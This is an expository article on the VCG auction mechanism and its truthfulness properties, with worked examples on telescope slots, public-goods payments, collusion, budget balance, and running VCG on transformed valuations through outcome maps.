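# The VCG mechanism and truthful mechanisms built by running it on transformed valuations

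## Valuations, allocations and what truthful means

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism divides goods among people when only they know what the goods are worth to them. Each participant reports values, the mechanism selects the allocation with the greatest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because that participant takes part. With these payments, nobody can gain by lying about their values. William Vickrey described the single-item case in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended it to more general problems.

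VCG maximizes total value, but a designer may have other aims, such as low payments or an allocation that a computer can find quickly. Many mechanisms with those aims still run VCG, but on altered valuations. For example, the designer may compute as if each item existed in several copies, or as if no buyer could use more than a fixed share of a good. Only some alterations keep truth-telling optimal. The subject belongs to mechanism design, which Nisan describes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* as a part of economic theory with an engineering outlook.

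### The auction model

A seller has a set $M$ of $m$ items, and $n$ buyers want them. A bundle is any subset of the items. Buyer $i$ has a valuation $v_i$, a function that gives the value of each bundle to that buyer in money. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. Only buyer $i$ knows $v_i$, which depends only on the bundle that buyer receives. Listing a valuation in full takes $2^m-1$ numbers, one for each non-empty bundle, which is more than a million for twenty items.

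An allocation gives each buyer $i$ a bundle $A_i$ so that no item goes to two buyers. Items may stay unsold. If buyer $i$ values the bundle at $v_i(A_i)$ and pays $p_i$, the buyer's utility is $v_i(A_i)-p_i$. A mechanism has one rule that turns the buyers' reports into an allocation and another that turns them into payments. A buyer's report may differ from their true valuation.

Suppose two astronomers, Ada and Ben, want time on a telescope with a morning slot and an evening slot. Their true values in dollars are:

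| | Morning | Evening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Social welfare is the sum of the buyers' values for what they receive. Its maximum is 15, when Ada gets the morning slot and Ben gets the evening slot. Swapping their slots yields 10, and giving both slots to one person yields 12 or 8.

Suppose the telescope's owner asks the buyers for their values, chooses the allocation with the greatest reported total, and charges each buyer the amount reported for the bundle received. If Ada is honest, she gets the morning slot, pays 10 and has a utility of 0. If she instead reports 4 for the morning, nothing for the evening alone and 4 for both, while Ben stays honest, the same allocation wins, with a reported total of 9 against 8 for giving Ben both slots. Ada pays 4 and is 6 better off. Any report above 3 for the morning would have worked, so she would like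 to report just over 3 to pay as little as possible, but that threshold depends on Ben's valuation, which she does not know. If she guesses too low and reports 2, Ben gets both slots (8 against 7) and welfare drops from 15 to 8.

When buyers underbid, the owner loses revenue and the items may also go to the wrong buyers, because the allocation rule maximises reported values instead of true ones. Charging nothing also fails, because every buyer then gains by exaggerating. Roughgarden (2008), in *Lectures on Combinatorial Auctions*, points out that when buyers pay what they bid, each also has a reason to spend resources outside the auction finding out about the others.

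### Welfare, surplus and guarantees

Social welfare does not include payments, because they only move money from buyers to the seller. Consumer surplus is social welfare minus the buyers' payments. If buyers in the telescope sale report honestly and pay what they report, welfare is 15 and consumer surplus is 0. VCG can leave buyers with almost as little. If one item is for sale and the two highest values are 100 and 99, the winner pays 99 and keeps a surplus of 1. In *Optimal Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization*, Ezra, Schoepflin and Shaulker (2024) aim to maximize consumer surplus, partly because some payments, such as hours in a queue, benefit nobody.

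A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful buyer never ends with negative utility. Without that property, buyers would have reason to stay away.

The approximation ratio measures how far a mechanism can fall short of a benchmark. It is the largest value, over all possible valuations, of the benchmark divided by what the mechanism achieves, so it is at least 1 and smaller is better. For example, suppose we sell all the items as one package to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. With Ada and Ben, this yields welfare 12 where 15 was possible, a ratio of 1.25 for that case alone. If $n$ buyers each want a different item, at value 1, the best allocation yields $n$ and the package sale yields 1, so the approximation ratio is at least $n$. It is exactly $n$, because no buyer values their share of the best allocation more than the whole package, and the best welfare is therefore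 at most $n$ times the winner's value.

The benchmark and the guaranteed quantity need not be of the same kind. Ezra and colleagues compare consumer surplus with the greatest possible welfare, $\mathrm{SW}$, and call a mechanism an $\alpha$-approximation when

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(v_i(A_i)-p_i\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{SW}}{\alpha}$$

for all valuations, the expectation being over the mechanism's own random choices. By this measure the package sale has no finite ratio at all, since two buyers with equal top values leave a surplus of zero.

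### Three notions of truthfulness

Write $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except buyer $i$. A mechanism without randomness is truthful if, for every buyer $i$, every true valuation $v_i$, every other report $v_i'$ and every $v_{-i}$,

$$v_i\big(A_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big)-p_i(v_i,v_{-i})\ \ge\ v_i\big(A_i(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-p_i(v_i',v_{-i}).$$

The true $v_i$ measures value on both sides. A lie changes what the buyer gets and pays, but not what the bundle is worth.

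The standard example is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid. Say Ada values the item at 10. If the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins at a price of 7, and a bid below 7 forgoes a gain of 3. If the best rival bid is 12, she can win only by paying 12, a loss of 2. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Nisan proves more generally that a deterministic mechanism is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a buyer's own report affects the payment only through the outcome it leads to. Second, the buyer always receives the best outcome, at those prices, that any report could have obtained. Charging buyers what they report breaks the first condition. The guarantee covers only buyers acting alone, so a group that coordinates its bids may still gain.

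A randomised mechanism can be truthful in two senses. It is universally truthful if it chooses at random among truthful deterministic mechanisms. It is truthful in expectation if an honest report maximises the buyer's expected utility over the mechanism's randomness. Universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation, but a small lottery is a counterexample to the converse.

One item is for sale to one buyer, whose value $v$ lies between 0 and 10. A buyer who reports $r$ receives the item with probability $r/10$, pays $r/2$ on receiving it, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected utility is

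$$\frac{r}{10}\Big(v-\frac r2\Big),$$

which is greatest at $r=v$. A buyer with value 8 expects $0.8\times 4=3.2$ from the truth, and 3.0 from reporting either 6 or 10. The lottery is truthful in expectation. To run it, the seller might draw a number $t$ evenly between 0 and 10 and hand over the item whenever $r\ge t$. A buyer who knew that $t$ was 3 would report 3 and pay 1.5 instead of 4, so the rule for that draw is not truthful.

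Charging the winner $t$ instead of $r/2$ makes the mechanism universally truthful. The buyer wins in the same cases and, with a report of 8, still pays 4 on average when winning. But each draw of $t$ is now a take-it-or-leave-it price, so honesty is optimal even for a buyer who has seen the draw.

The difference matters when buyers dislike risk. Suppose the buyer with value 8 judges a gain by its square root. In the first lottery, reporting truthfully is worth $0.8\times\sqrt4=1.6$, while reporting 10 guarantees the item and is worth $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so the buyer overstates. This is why *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2016) treats truthfulness in expectation as unsuitable for bidders who are not risk neutral. Individual rationality can also hold in expectation but fail in some outcomes. If the seller collected $r^2/20$ in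 advance, win or lose, expected utilities would stay the same, but an honest buyer with value 8 would lose 3.2 whenever they didn't win the item.

With two bidders and a single item, truthfulness in expectation allows nothing that universal truthfulness doesn't. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) shows how to convert any individually rational mechanism that is truthful in expectation into a universally truthful one with the same behaviour. For three bidders who each have three possible values, the same paper gives a mechanism that cannot be converted this way. The gap is larger when computation is limited. In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) construct a sale of identical units in which every universally truthful mechanism with an approximation ratio below 2 by a fixed margin needs exponential communication,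 while a fast mechanism that is truthful in expectation can get arbitrarily close to 1.

### Classes of valuations

Few guarantees hold for arbitrary valuations, mainly because of complements, which are items worth more together than apart. For example, a take-off slot at one airport may be worthless to an airline without a landing slot at another. Most results therefore assume one of several forms of "no complements".

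An additive valuation values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, so items worth 3 and 5 are worth 8 together. Under a unit-demand valuation, a bundle is worth as much as its most valuable item, so the same pair is worth 5.

Both satisfy the gross substitutes condition, which means that raising some prices never reduces demand for the items whose prices stayed the same. Ada's valuation (10 for the morning slot, 4 for the evening slot and 12 for both) satisfies it too. When the morning slot is priced at 5 and the evening slot at 1, she does best by buying both, for a utility of 6. If the morning price rises to 9, she drops the morning slot but still wants the evening one.

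A valuation is submodular if an item adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. Equivalently, $v(S)+v(T)\ge v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)$ for all bundles $S$ and $T$. Every gross substitutes valuation is submodular, but Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, give a simple example of a submodular valuation that is not gross substitutes. Three items are worth 2, 2 and 4 alone, and the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, capped at 4. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the buyer takes the first two items, for a utility of 3. If the first item's price rises to 2, the buyer takes only the third item and no longer demands the second, although its price has not changed.

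XOS valuations form a still wider class. Each is the maximum of several additive functions. For example, suppose any one or two of three items are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. This valuation is the maximum of four additive functions: three that put 2 on one item and 0 on the others, and a fourth that puts 1 on each. It is not submodular, because the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1. Every submodular valuation is XOS, however. Each ordering of the items gives an additive function that assigns each item the value it adds to the items before it. For a bundle $S$, the orderings that start with the items of $S$ give exactly $v(S)$. The other orderings give at most $v(S)$, because under a submodular valuation an item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it.

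The widest of these classes is subadditive valuations, which satisfy $v(S)+v(T)\ge v(S\cup T)$ for all bundles $S$ and $T$. In one example with three items, any single item is worth 2, any pair is worth 3 and all three are worth 5. This valuation is subadditive because splitting a bundle never lowers the total value. It is not XOS, because any additive function worth 5 on all three items gives some pair at least $10/3$, which exceeds the pair's value of 3. It also allows items to be complements, since to a buyer who already owns one item, either of the others adds 1 but the two together add 3.

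The classes therefore nest, each strictly inside the next:

$$\text{unit-demand}\subset\text{gross substitutes}\subset\text{submodular}\subset\text{XOS}\subset\text{subadditive}.$$

Lehmann and colleagues prove that, with three or more items, gross substitutes valuations have measure zero among all valuations, while submodular ones have positive measure. A theorem for gross substitutes therefore applies to a much smaller set of valuations than the same theorem for submodular valuations would, and a tiny error in a valuation's numbers can take it outside the gross substitutes class.

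In a multi-unit valuation, the items are identical and only their number matters. Some of these valuations belong to classes in this chain. For example, if one unit is worth 6, two are worth 10 and three are worth 11, the successive units add 6, 4 and 1. Because these additions never rise, the valuation is submodular, and for identical units this also makes it gross substitutes. The XOS and subadditive examples above are also multi-unit. Other multi-unit valuations are outside the chain. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, illustrates step functions with a valuation of 7 for two to four units and 23 for five or more. This valuation is not subadditive, because five units are worth 23 together but only 14 when split into bundles of two and three.

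A designer with an aim other than welfare can compute an altered valuation from each buyer's report, find the allocation that maximises welfare under the altered valuations, and charge each buyer the loss they cause the others, measured by those same valuations. That allocation may be impossible in the real sale (Ezra and colleagues, for example, allocate copies of items that do not exist), so a further step converts it into one the seller can deliver, without giving buyers a new reason to lie. The designer must then prove an approximation ratio for the result.

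## Computing the VCG allocation and payments

The second-price auction is VCG with a single item. Vickrey proposed it in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, as the sealed-bid counterpart of an ascending auction, where bidding stops at about the second-highest value.

Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid, and concluded that this would not be better than charging the second-highest. Suppose three buyers have values 10, 8 and 5. If the others bid honestly, the buyer with value 8 can bid 11, win, pay 5 and gain 3, and the item does not go to the buyer who values it most.

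The second-highest bid is the loss that the winner causes the others. If the buyer with value 10 stayed away, the buyer with value 8 would get the item, so the winner's presence causes the others a loss of 8. The losers cause no loss, so they pay nothing. With any number of items, VCG charges each buyer the loss that their presence causes the others.

### The procedure

1. Collect a report $v_i$ from every buyer.
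2. Find the allocation $A$ with the greatest total reported value. Call that total $W$.
3. For each buyer $i$ who receives something, solve the problem again without that buyer. Call the others' best total $W_{-i}$.
4. Charge buyer $i$ the difference between what the others could have had and what they do have:

$$p_i = W_{-i}-\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(A_j).$$

Buyers who receive nothing can skip step 3. The others already have the best allocation available to them, so the payment is zero.

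Suppose three buyers report these values for items A and B:

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Buyer 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Buyer 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Leaving an item unsold never raises the total reported value, so there are nine allocations to compare. The next table gives the total for each.

| | B to buyer 1 | B to buyer 2 | B to buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A to buyer 1** | 9 | 8 | 9 |
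| **A to buyer 2** | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **A to buyer 3** | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The maximum is 10, with A going to buyer 2 and B to buyer 1. Deleting a buyer's row and column leaves the entries for the problem without that buyer. The largest remaining entry is 8 without buyer 1, 9 without buyer 2, and still 10 without buyer 3.

| | Receives | Others' best total without this buyer | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Pays | Utility |
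|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Buyer 2 | A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Buyer 3 | nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The seller collects 7 of the 10 units of welfare, and consumer surplus is 3.

Buyer 1 values A more than B but receives B, so it might try to win A by exaggerating. Suppose buyer 1 reports 8 for A and leaves its other numbers unchanged. The best total is now 11, with A going to buyer 1 and B to buyer 3. Buyer 1 pays $8-3=5$ for an item worth 6, so its utility falls from 2 to 1.

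Buyer 1 could not do better with any other lie. Whatever buyer 1 reports, the other two buyers' reports set buyer 1's prices at 5 for A, 3 for B and 8 for both. At those prices, buyer 1 gets a utility of 2 from B, but would get only 1 from A alone or from both items. The prices differ from buyer to buyer. Buyer 1 pays 3 for B, but buyer 3 would have to pay 4, because giving B to buyer 3 would reduce the others' total from 10 to 6.

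### The general payment and the proof

According to Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade. Clarke and Groves then developed the same kind of payment for problems that need not involve an auction.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a firm whose head uses division managers' reports to make a decision that affects every division. A manager judged only on their own division's profit may gain by reporting falsely. Groves therefore adds to each division's profit the amount that the head expects the other divisions to earn, given the reports, and subtracts a constant, which he compares to a franchise price. Each manager then does best by reporting accurately, provided the others do too.

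In an auction, the corresponding payment is

$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i})-\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(A_j),$$

where $h_i$ is any function of the other buyers' reports. Payments of this form are called Groves payments. They make honesty optimal whatever the others report. To prove this, let $v_i$ be buyer $i$'s true valuation and keep the others' reports fixed. The mechanism chooses $A$ if buyer $i$ is honest, and $A'$ if buyer $i$ reports something else.

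1. Honesty gives buyer $i$ a utility of $v_i(A_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(A_j)-h_i(v_{-i})$.
2. The lie gives $v_i(A_i')+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(A_j')-h_i(v_{-i})$. The first term still uses the true $v_i$.
3. The term $h_i(v_{-i})$ is the same in both lines, because buyer $i$'s report does not enter it.
4. When buyer $i$ is honest, the mechanism chooses $A$ to maximise $v_i(X_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(X_j)$ over all allocations $X$. The allocation $A'$ is one of these, so its total cannot be greater than that of $A$.

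The payment makes buyer $i$'s utility equal to total welfare, up to a term the buyer cannot influence. An honest report lets the mechanism maximise that welfare, so reporting honestly is at least as good for the buyer as lying.

The proof allows some unattractive choices of $h_i$. If $h_i=0$ for everyone in the example, the seller gives away the items and also pays 5 each to buyers 1 and 2 and 10 to buyer 3, for a total of 20. If $h_i=12$ for everyone, buyer 1 must pay 7 for an item worth 5.

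VCG uses $h_i(v_{-i})=W_{-i}$, which is known as the Clarke rule. It has two useful consequences:

- **Payments are never negative.** The bundles that the others receive in $A$ would also be available to them if buyer $i$ were absent. Their best total without buyer $i$ is therefore at least $\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(A_j)$, so $p_i\ge 0$.
- **The mechanism is individually rational.** An honest buyer's utility is $W-W_{-i}$, which is the amount the buyer adds to total welfare. The best allocation without buyer $i$ is still possible when the buyer is present and receives nothing. Since nothing is worth 0, $W\ge W_{-i}$.

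The second argument works because no allocation harms a buyer. This can fail for goods that everyone shares, which Clarke (1971) studied in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*. In his scheme, society first assigns each person a share of the cost. Each person then pays a fixed charge, which their own report cannot change, and a variable charge for any change their report makes to the group's decision.

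For example, a town is deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 90, and each of three residents has an assigned share of 30. The bridge is worth 50, 35 and 20 to them, so after paying their shares they would gain 20, gain 5 and lose 10. The town builds the bridge because the total is positive. Without the first resident, the total would be −5 and the town would not build it. The first resident therefore pays an extra 5, the net loss to the other two. Neither of the others changes the decision, so they pay only their shares. The scheme is not individually rational, because the third resident ends up 10 worse off.

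### When no other payments work

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that always choose an efficient allocation (one with the greatest true welfare) while making honesty optimal for each participant, whatever the others do. A designer who wants both properties must therefore use payments from the Groves family.

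*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) studies what happens when the designer can rule out some valuations in advance. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) gives a convenient version of the result, in which Groves payments remain the only ones that make an efficient mechanism truthful if each buyer's set of possible valuations is convex and includes the valuation of zero for every bundle. Convex means that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. Submodular valuations satisfy this condition because averaging two of them preserves the inequality that defines them.

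A one-item example shows why gaps between the possible values matter. Suppose the best rival bid is 7. An efficient mechanism must give buyer $i$ the item if their value is above 7 and withhold it if their value is below 7. The buyer's report can affect their payment only by determining whether they win, so there is one price for winning and one for losing. A buyer with value 7.01 must prefer winning, and a buyer with value 6.99 must prefer losing. The same holds for values arbitrarily close to 7, so the price for winning must exceed the price for losing by exactly 7. The designer can still set the price for losing through the choice of $h_i$. If the buyer's value could only be 0 or 10, any difference between 0 and 10 would make truthful reporting optimal, including 9, which does not correspond to a Groves payment.

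Maniyar shows that the Clarke rule is the only choice of $h_i$ that satisfies individual rationality and never pays buyers. If buyer $i$ values everything at zero, the others get $W_{-i}$, so buyer $i$ pays $h_i(v_{-i})-W_{-i}$. This payment cannot be positive, by individual rationality, or negative, because the mechanism never pays buyers. So $h_i(v_{-i})=W_{-i}$. Since $h_i$ does not depend on buyer $i$'s report, the same holds for every other valuation of buyer $i$.

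A designer who dislikes what VCG charges must therefore give up efficiency, truthfulness, individual rationality or the ban on paying buyers.

### Computation and surplus

Step 4 of the proof assumes that $A$ is exactly optimal. If the allocation is only approximately optimal, a buyer may profit by lying. With $n$ buyers and $m$ items, there are $(n+1)^m$ allocations, because each item can go to any buyer or stay unsold. For ten buyers and twenty items, that is about $6.7\times10^{20}$. Fast matching algorithms find the optimum for unit-demand buyers, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. To compute the payments, VCG also has to find the optimal allocation without each winner in turn.

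Competition can leave the buyers with very little surplus. Vickrey analysed $N$ bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest value averages $N/(N+1)$ and the second-highest averages $(N-1)/(N+1)$. The winner's surplus averages the difference, $1/(N+1)$, which is $1/N$ of expected welfare. With ten bidders, the seller collects 90% of expected welfare on average. Later mechanisms lower the payments by using a less efficient allocation.

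### Zero revenue

VCG can also give the seller zero revenue. The simplest cause is a lack of competition, as when two buyers each want one of three identical licences. Complements can also cause it, even when a losing buyer was willing to pay. Maniyar uses the standard example from Ausubel and Milgrom. Buyer 1 wants two items together and values the pair at 2. Buyer 2 wants only the first item and buyer 3 wants only the second, and each values that item at 2.

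The best allocation gives buyers 2 and 3 one item each, for a total value of 4. Without buyer 2, the best total is 2. Buyer 3 also gets a value of 2 in the chosen allocation, so buyer 2 pays nothing. By the same calculation, buyer 3 also pays nothing. Revenue is therefore zero, although buyer 1 would have paid up to 2. Without buyer 3, the winner would have paid 2, so adding a bidder reduced the seller's revenue from 2 to zero.

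This outcome is also unstable, because the seller and buyer 1 would both be better off trading the pair at a price of 1. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves.

Maniyar describes a case from the US Federal Communications Commission's 2016–17 spectrum auction. The first stage settled how many frequency blocks each bidder won, and the second used VCG to decide which blocks they received. In the second stage, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a combined \$12.2 million for their blocks in the area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, and paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about \$237,000 for a block that U.S. Cellular received for free.

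Maniyar proposes keeping the efficient allocation but choosing the most equal division of welfare in the core, counting the seller as a participant. One division is more equal than another if, for every number $k$, the $k$ worst-off participants together receive at least as much. This is only a partial ordering, so a set of divisions may have no most equal member. Maniyar proves that the core has one whenever the buyers are substitutes, meaning that removing any group of buyers reduces welfare by at least the sum of the losses from removing its members one at a time.

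Let $m_i=W-W_{-i}$ be buyer $i$'s utility under VCG. In the most equal division the seller receives an amount $\sigma$, and each buyer keeps the smaller of $\sigma$ and $m_i$. The shares must add up to total welfare, so $\sigma$ solves

$$\sigma+\sum_i \min\{\sigma,m_i\}=W.$$

Suppose the two buyers who want one licence each value it at 10 and 8. VCG charges them nothing, so $m_1=10$, $m_2=8$ and $W=18$. The equation gives $\sigma=6$, so the buyers pay 4 and 2. In the earlier sale of items A and B, the VCG division is already the most equal one, because the seller receives 7, which is more than each buyer's utility.

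The theorem does not cover the example with complements, because removing buyers 2 and 3 together reduces the total value by 2, while the losses from removing them separately sum to 4. That example still has a most equal core division, in which the seller receives 2 and buyers 2 and 3 pay 1 each. But Maniyar also gives an example without substitutes where the core has no such division.

An auction that charged these amounts would not be truthful. If the licence buyer with value 10 reported 1, the reported welfare would be 9 and $\sigma$ would be 4. The buyer would still get a licence, pay nothing, and have a utility of 10 instead of 6. Maniyar therefore replaces the auction with a bargaining game. The seller proposes a division and the buyers respond in turn. A buyer who refuses leaves with an exit payment, and the seller continues bargaining with the others. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium,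 where each participant acts optimally at every point in the game, the result is the most equal division. However, the game's rules use the buyers' marginal contributions, which the participants must already know, so a seller who needs the auction to discover the buyers' values cannot use this solution.

### Collusion

In a truthful mechanism, no bidder can gain by lying alone, but a group of bidders may gain by colluding. In a second-price auction with values 100, 99 and 20, the top bidder would save 79 if the second bidder stayed away, and could share the savings with them. Vickrey warned that, once the bids were in, the winner and a corrupt sales agent might bribe the second bidder to keep quiet while they set the price at the third-highest bid. *Bidder collusion* (2006) ranks collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to revenue in auctions generally.

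With complements, colluding buyers can win items that the efficient allocation would give to someone else. In the earlier example, buyer 1 values a pair of items at 2. If buyers 2 and 3 now value their single items at only 0.5 each and everyone is honest, buyer 1 wins the pair and pays 1. If buyers 2 and 3 both report 2 instead, they win and pay nothing. Each gains 0.5, while welfare falls from 2 to 1. Neither would tell this lie alone, because a lone liar would pay 1.5 for an item they value at 0.5.

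One person can do the same under two names. Someone who values the pair at 1 could enter as two bidders, each reporting 2 for a different item, and receive both for free.

### Money that leaves the group

Revenue isn't a loss to society if it goes to a seller outside the group of bidders. But sometimes there is no such seller, such as when housemates use an auction to decide who gets the largest room. Their payments must then go to someone outside the group, because returning the money to the housemates would affect their incentives to bid honestly.

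*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) uses the example of a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, which raises 6. If the group split this equally, each bidder would get back 2, but the second bidder could then bid 8.7, still lose, and raise everyone's refund to 2.9. To keep bidding truthful, a refund must not depend on the recipient's own bid. For example, each bidder could receive a third of what the auction would have raised without them. The refunds would then be 1/3, 1/3 and 2, so more than half of the money would still leave the group.

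No choice of $h_i$ removes the problem completely. Take two people and one item. Adding their Groves payments and setting the total to zero gives

$$h_1(v_2)+h_2(v_1)=\max(v_1,v_2).$$

Let each value be either 0 or 1. Adding this equation for the cases $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives $h_1(0)+h_1(1)+h_2(0)+h_2(1)=1$. Adding it for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ gives the same left side, but the right side is 2. So the payments cannot always balance. By the uniqueness results, this is true of every efficient truthful mechanism if the two people may have any non-negative values.

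In Clarke's scheme for public goods, contributions always equal or exceed the cost. The residents in the bridge example pay 95 for a bridge that costs 90. Clarke argued that the excess becomes negligible in larger groups. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, he calculated that the excess is at most 0.05% of the cost with more than ten participants and a 10% gap between the prices society assigns them and those implied by the reports.

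The payments can also produce a deficit. If a seller with a private cost of 4 trades with a buyer with a private value of 10, the externality payments charge the buyer 4 and pay the seller 10, so someone else must supply the remaining 6. Vickrey found the same problem in a scheme where a public agency buys from all the sellers of a good and sells to all its buyers. He doubted that the scheme's benefits could justify the public money it would need. He also noted that suppliers would have an incentive to merge, because larger firms would receive better prices.

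Odahara proposes to balance the budget by keeping bidders uncertain about the payment rule. Before the bidding, the organiser publishes two rules and a procedure for choosing between them that does not depend on the bids. With bids of 9, 6 and 1, the first rule charges the winner 6 and gives each loser 3, while the second charges nobody. Both rules balance the budget exactly, and each bidder's highest possible payment equals their payment in the original auction. Bidders who care only about the worst case therefore have the same incentives as before, but the incentives change for those who give the first rule any weight. For example, the second-highest bidder could bid 8 instead of 6 and raise their possible refund from 3 to 4 without worsening their worst case.

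## Checking that a transformed valuation keeps truth-telling optimal

VCG makes truth-telling optimal for a buyer when it uses the buyer's true valuation to choose the allocation and set the payments. If the designer runs VCG on a transformed valuation, this guarantee is not automatic. It still holds if the transformed valuation equals the buyer's true value for what the seller actually delivers.

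### The outcome-map test

An outcome map $h$ is a fixed rule that turns each outcome $a$ of the altered problem into what a buyer really receives, $h(a)$. Different buyers may have different maps. From here on, $v_i'$ is buyer $i$'s transformed valuation, not a false report. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Fix $h$ before seeing any reports.
2. From each report $v_i$, compute $v_i'(a)=v_i(h(a))$ for every outcome $a$ of the altered problem.
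3. Run VCG on the transformed valuations. This selects an outcome $a$ and a payment $p_i$ for each buyer.
4. Give buyer $i$ what $h(a)$ specifies and charge $p_i$.

Suppose honesty leads to outcome $a$ and payment $p_i$, while some lie leads to outcome $b$ and payment $q_i$. If $v_i$ is the buyer's true valuation, then

$$v_i(h(a))-p_i \;=\; v_i'(a)-p_i\;\ge\; v_i'(b)-q_i\;=\;v_i(h(b))-q_i.$$

Both equalities follow from the definition of $v_i'$, which makes the buyer's real utility equal to their utility in the altered problem, whether or not they lie. The inequality holds because VCG is truthful. An honest report makes the mechanism enter $v_i'$ into VCG, and no other entry would give a buyer whose true valuation is $v_i'$ higher utility. Individual rationality carries over because the two utilities are equal. Ezra and colleagues use this argument to show that their auction with copies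 is truthful.

For example, let $v'(S)$ be the value of the best single item in $S$. In the telescope sale, Ada values the morning slot at 10, the evening slot at 4 and both at 12, and Ben values them at 6, 5 and 8. The transformation lowers their values for both slots to 10 and 6. VCG still gives Ada the morning and Ben the evening, but the payments change:

| | Pays under ordinary VCG | Pays under the transformation |
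|---|---|---|
| Ada | $8-5=3$ | $6-5=1$ |
| Ben | $12-10=2$ | $10-10=0$ |

Consumer surplus rises from 10 to 14, because neither buyer's absence would now let the other benefit from a second slot.

This transformation passes the test if we let $h(S)$ be the right to take any one item from $S$. That right is worth exactly as much as the best item in $S$, and $h$ doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation, although which item is best does. The seller can also choose for the buyer, by handing over the item in $S$ with the highest reported value. An honest buyer then gets their best item in $S$, while a liar gets an item worth at most as much as the right to choose.

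### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Suppose Ben now wants only the morning slot, which he values at 7, and Ada's values are unchanged. Under the same transformation, Ada gets the evening and Ben gets the morning, for a total of 11. Giving Ada the morning would yield only 10. Ada pays nothing, because Ben would get the morning even if she were absent, so her utility is 4.

**The seller delivers $a$ instead of $h(a)$.** Suppose the seller hands over whole bundles, and Ada's bundle includes any slot that nobody else wants. She can then claim to want only the morning, at 10. VCG gives her the morning at a price of 7, and the evening comes with it. The two slots are worth 12 to her, so her utility is 5, compared with 4 if she tells the truth. If the seller had delivered only the morning, lying would have left her with 3.

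**The seller charges the payments from VCG on the original valuations.** With honest reports, ordinary VCG would sell Ada both slots for 7. If the seller charges her 7 but delivers only the evening slot, she loses 3. She could get the same slot for free by claiming to want only the evening, at a value of 4, so her payment depends on her report even when the outcome stays the same.

A smaller change to the payments preserves truthfulness but not individual rationality. Suppose the seller uses the original valuations only to calculate the others' best total in a buyer's absence. Ben's report doesn't affect this total, so he has no reason to lie. Ada's best total without him is now 12, and she gets 4 when he is present, so Ben pays $12-4=8$ for a slot worth 7 to him. If the seller used the transformed valuations for both amounts, Ben would pay $10-4=6$.

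**The seller chooses $h$ after seeing the reports.** Suppose the seller auctions a ticket for one slot, then decides to give the winner whichever slot they reported as less valuable. If Ada reports honestly, the ticket is worth 4 to her and nothing to Ben, so she wins the evening slot for free. If she instead reports 9 for the morning and 10 for the evening, she wins the morning slot for free, which is worth 10 to her.

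A buyer can gain by lying if her report affects another buyer's map, even if it doesn't affect her own. If only the morning slot is for sale, Ada pays 7 for it. Suppose that whenever Ada reports more than 12, the seller lets Ben compete only for half of the slot, which is worth 3 to him. Ada can then report 13 and pay 3. Her lie doesn't change her own map, but it changes Ben's transformed valuation and therefore her price.

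### Restricting the allocations to a fixed set

A designer can also leave the valuations alone and rule out some allocations. An allocation algorithm is maximal-in-range if there is a set $R$ of allocations, fixed before any report is seen, such that for all reports the algorithm chooses

$$A\in\arg\max_{X\in R}\ \sum_i v_i(X_i).$$

VCG over $R$ uses the usual payments, except that the other buyers' best total value without buyer $i$ must also come from an allocation in $R$. This mechanism passes the outcome-map test, with $R$ as the set of outcomes in the altered problem and a map that leaves every outcome unchanged. It ignores the buyers' values for allocations outside $R$. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, call $R$ an allocation bank and note that the mechanism needs only $n+1$ runs of a procedure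 that optimises over $R$.

If the seller can deliver $h(a)$ to all buyers at once for every $a$, then running VCG on the transformed valuations is the same as optimising over the real outcomes $h(a)$. For example, the best-single-item transformation is equivalent to allowing only allocations that give each buyer at most one item. An outcome map does more than restrict the outcomes when the altered problem has allocations that the seller cannot deliver to all buyers at once, as happens with copies of items.

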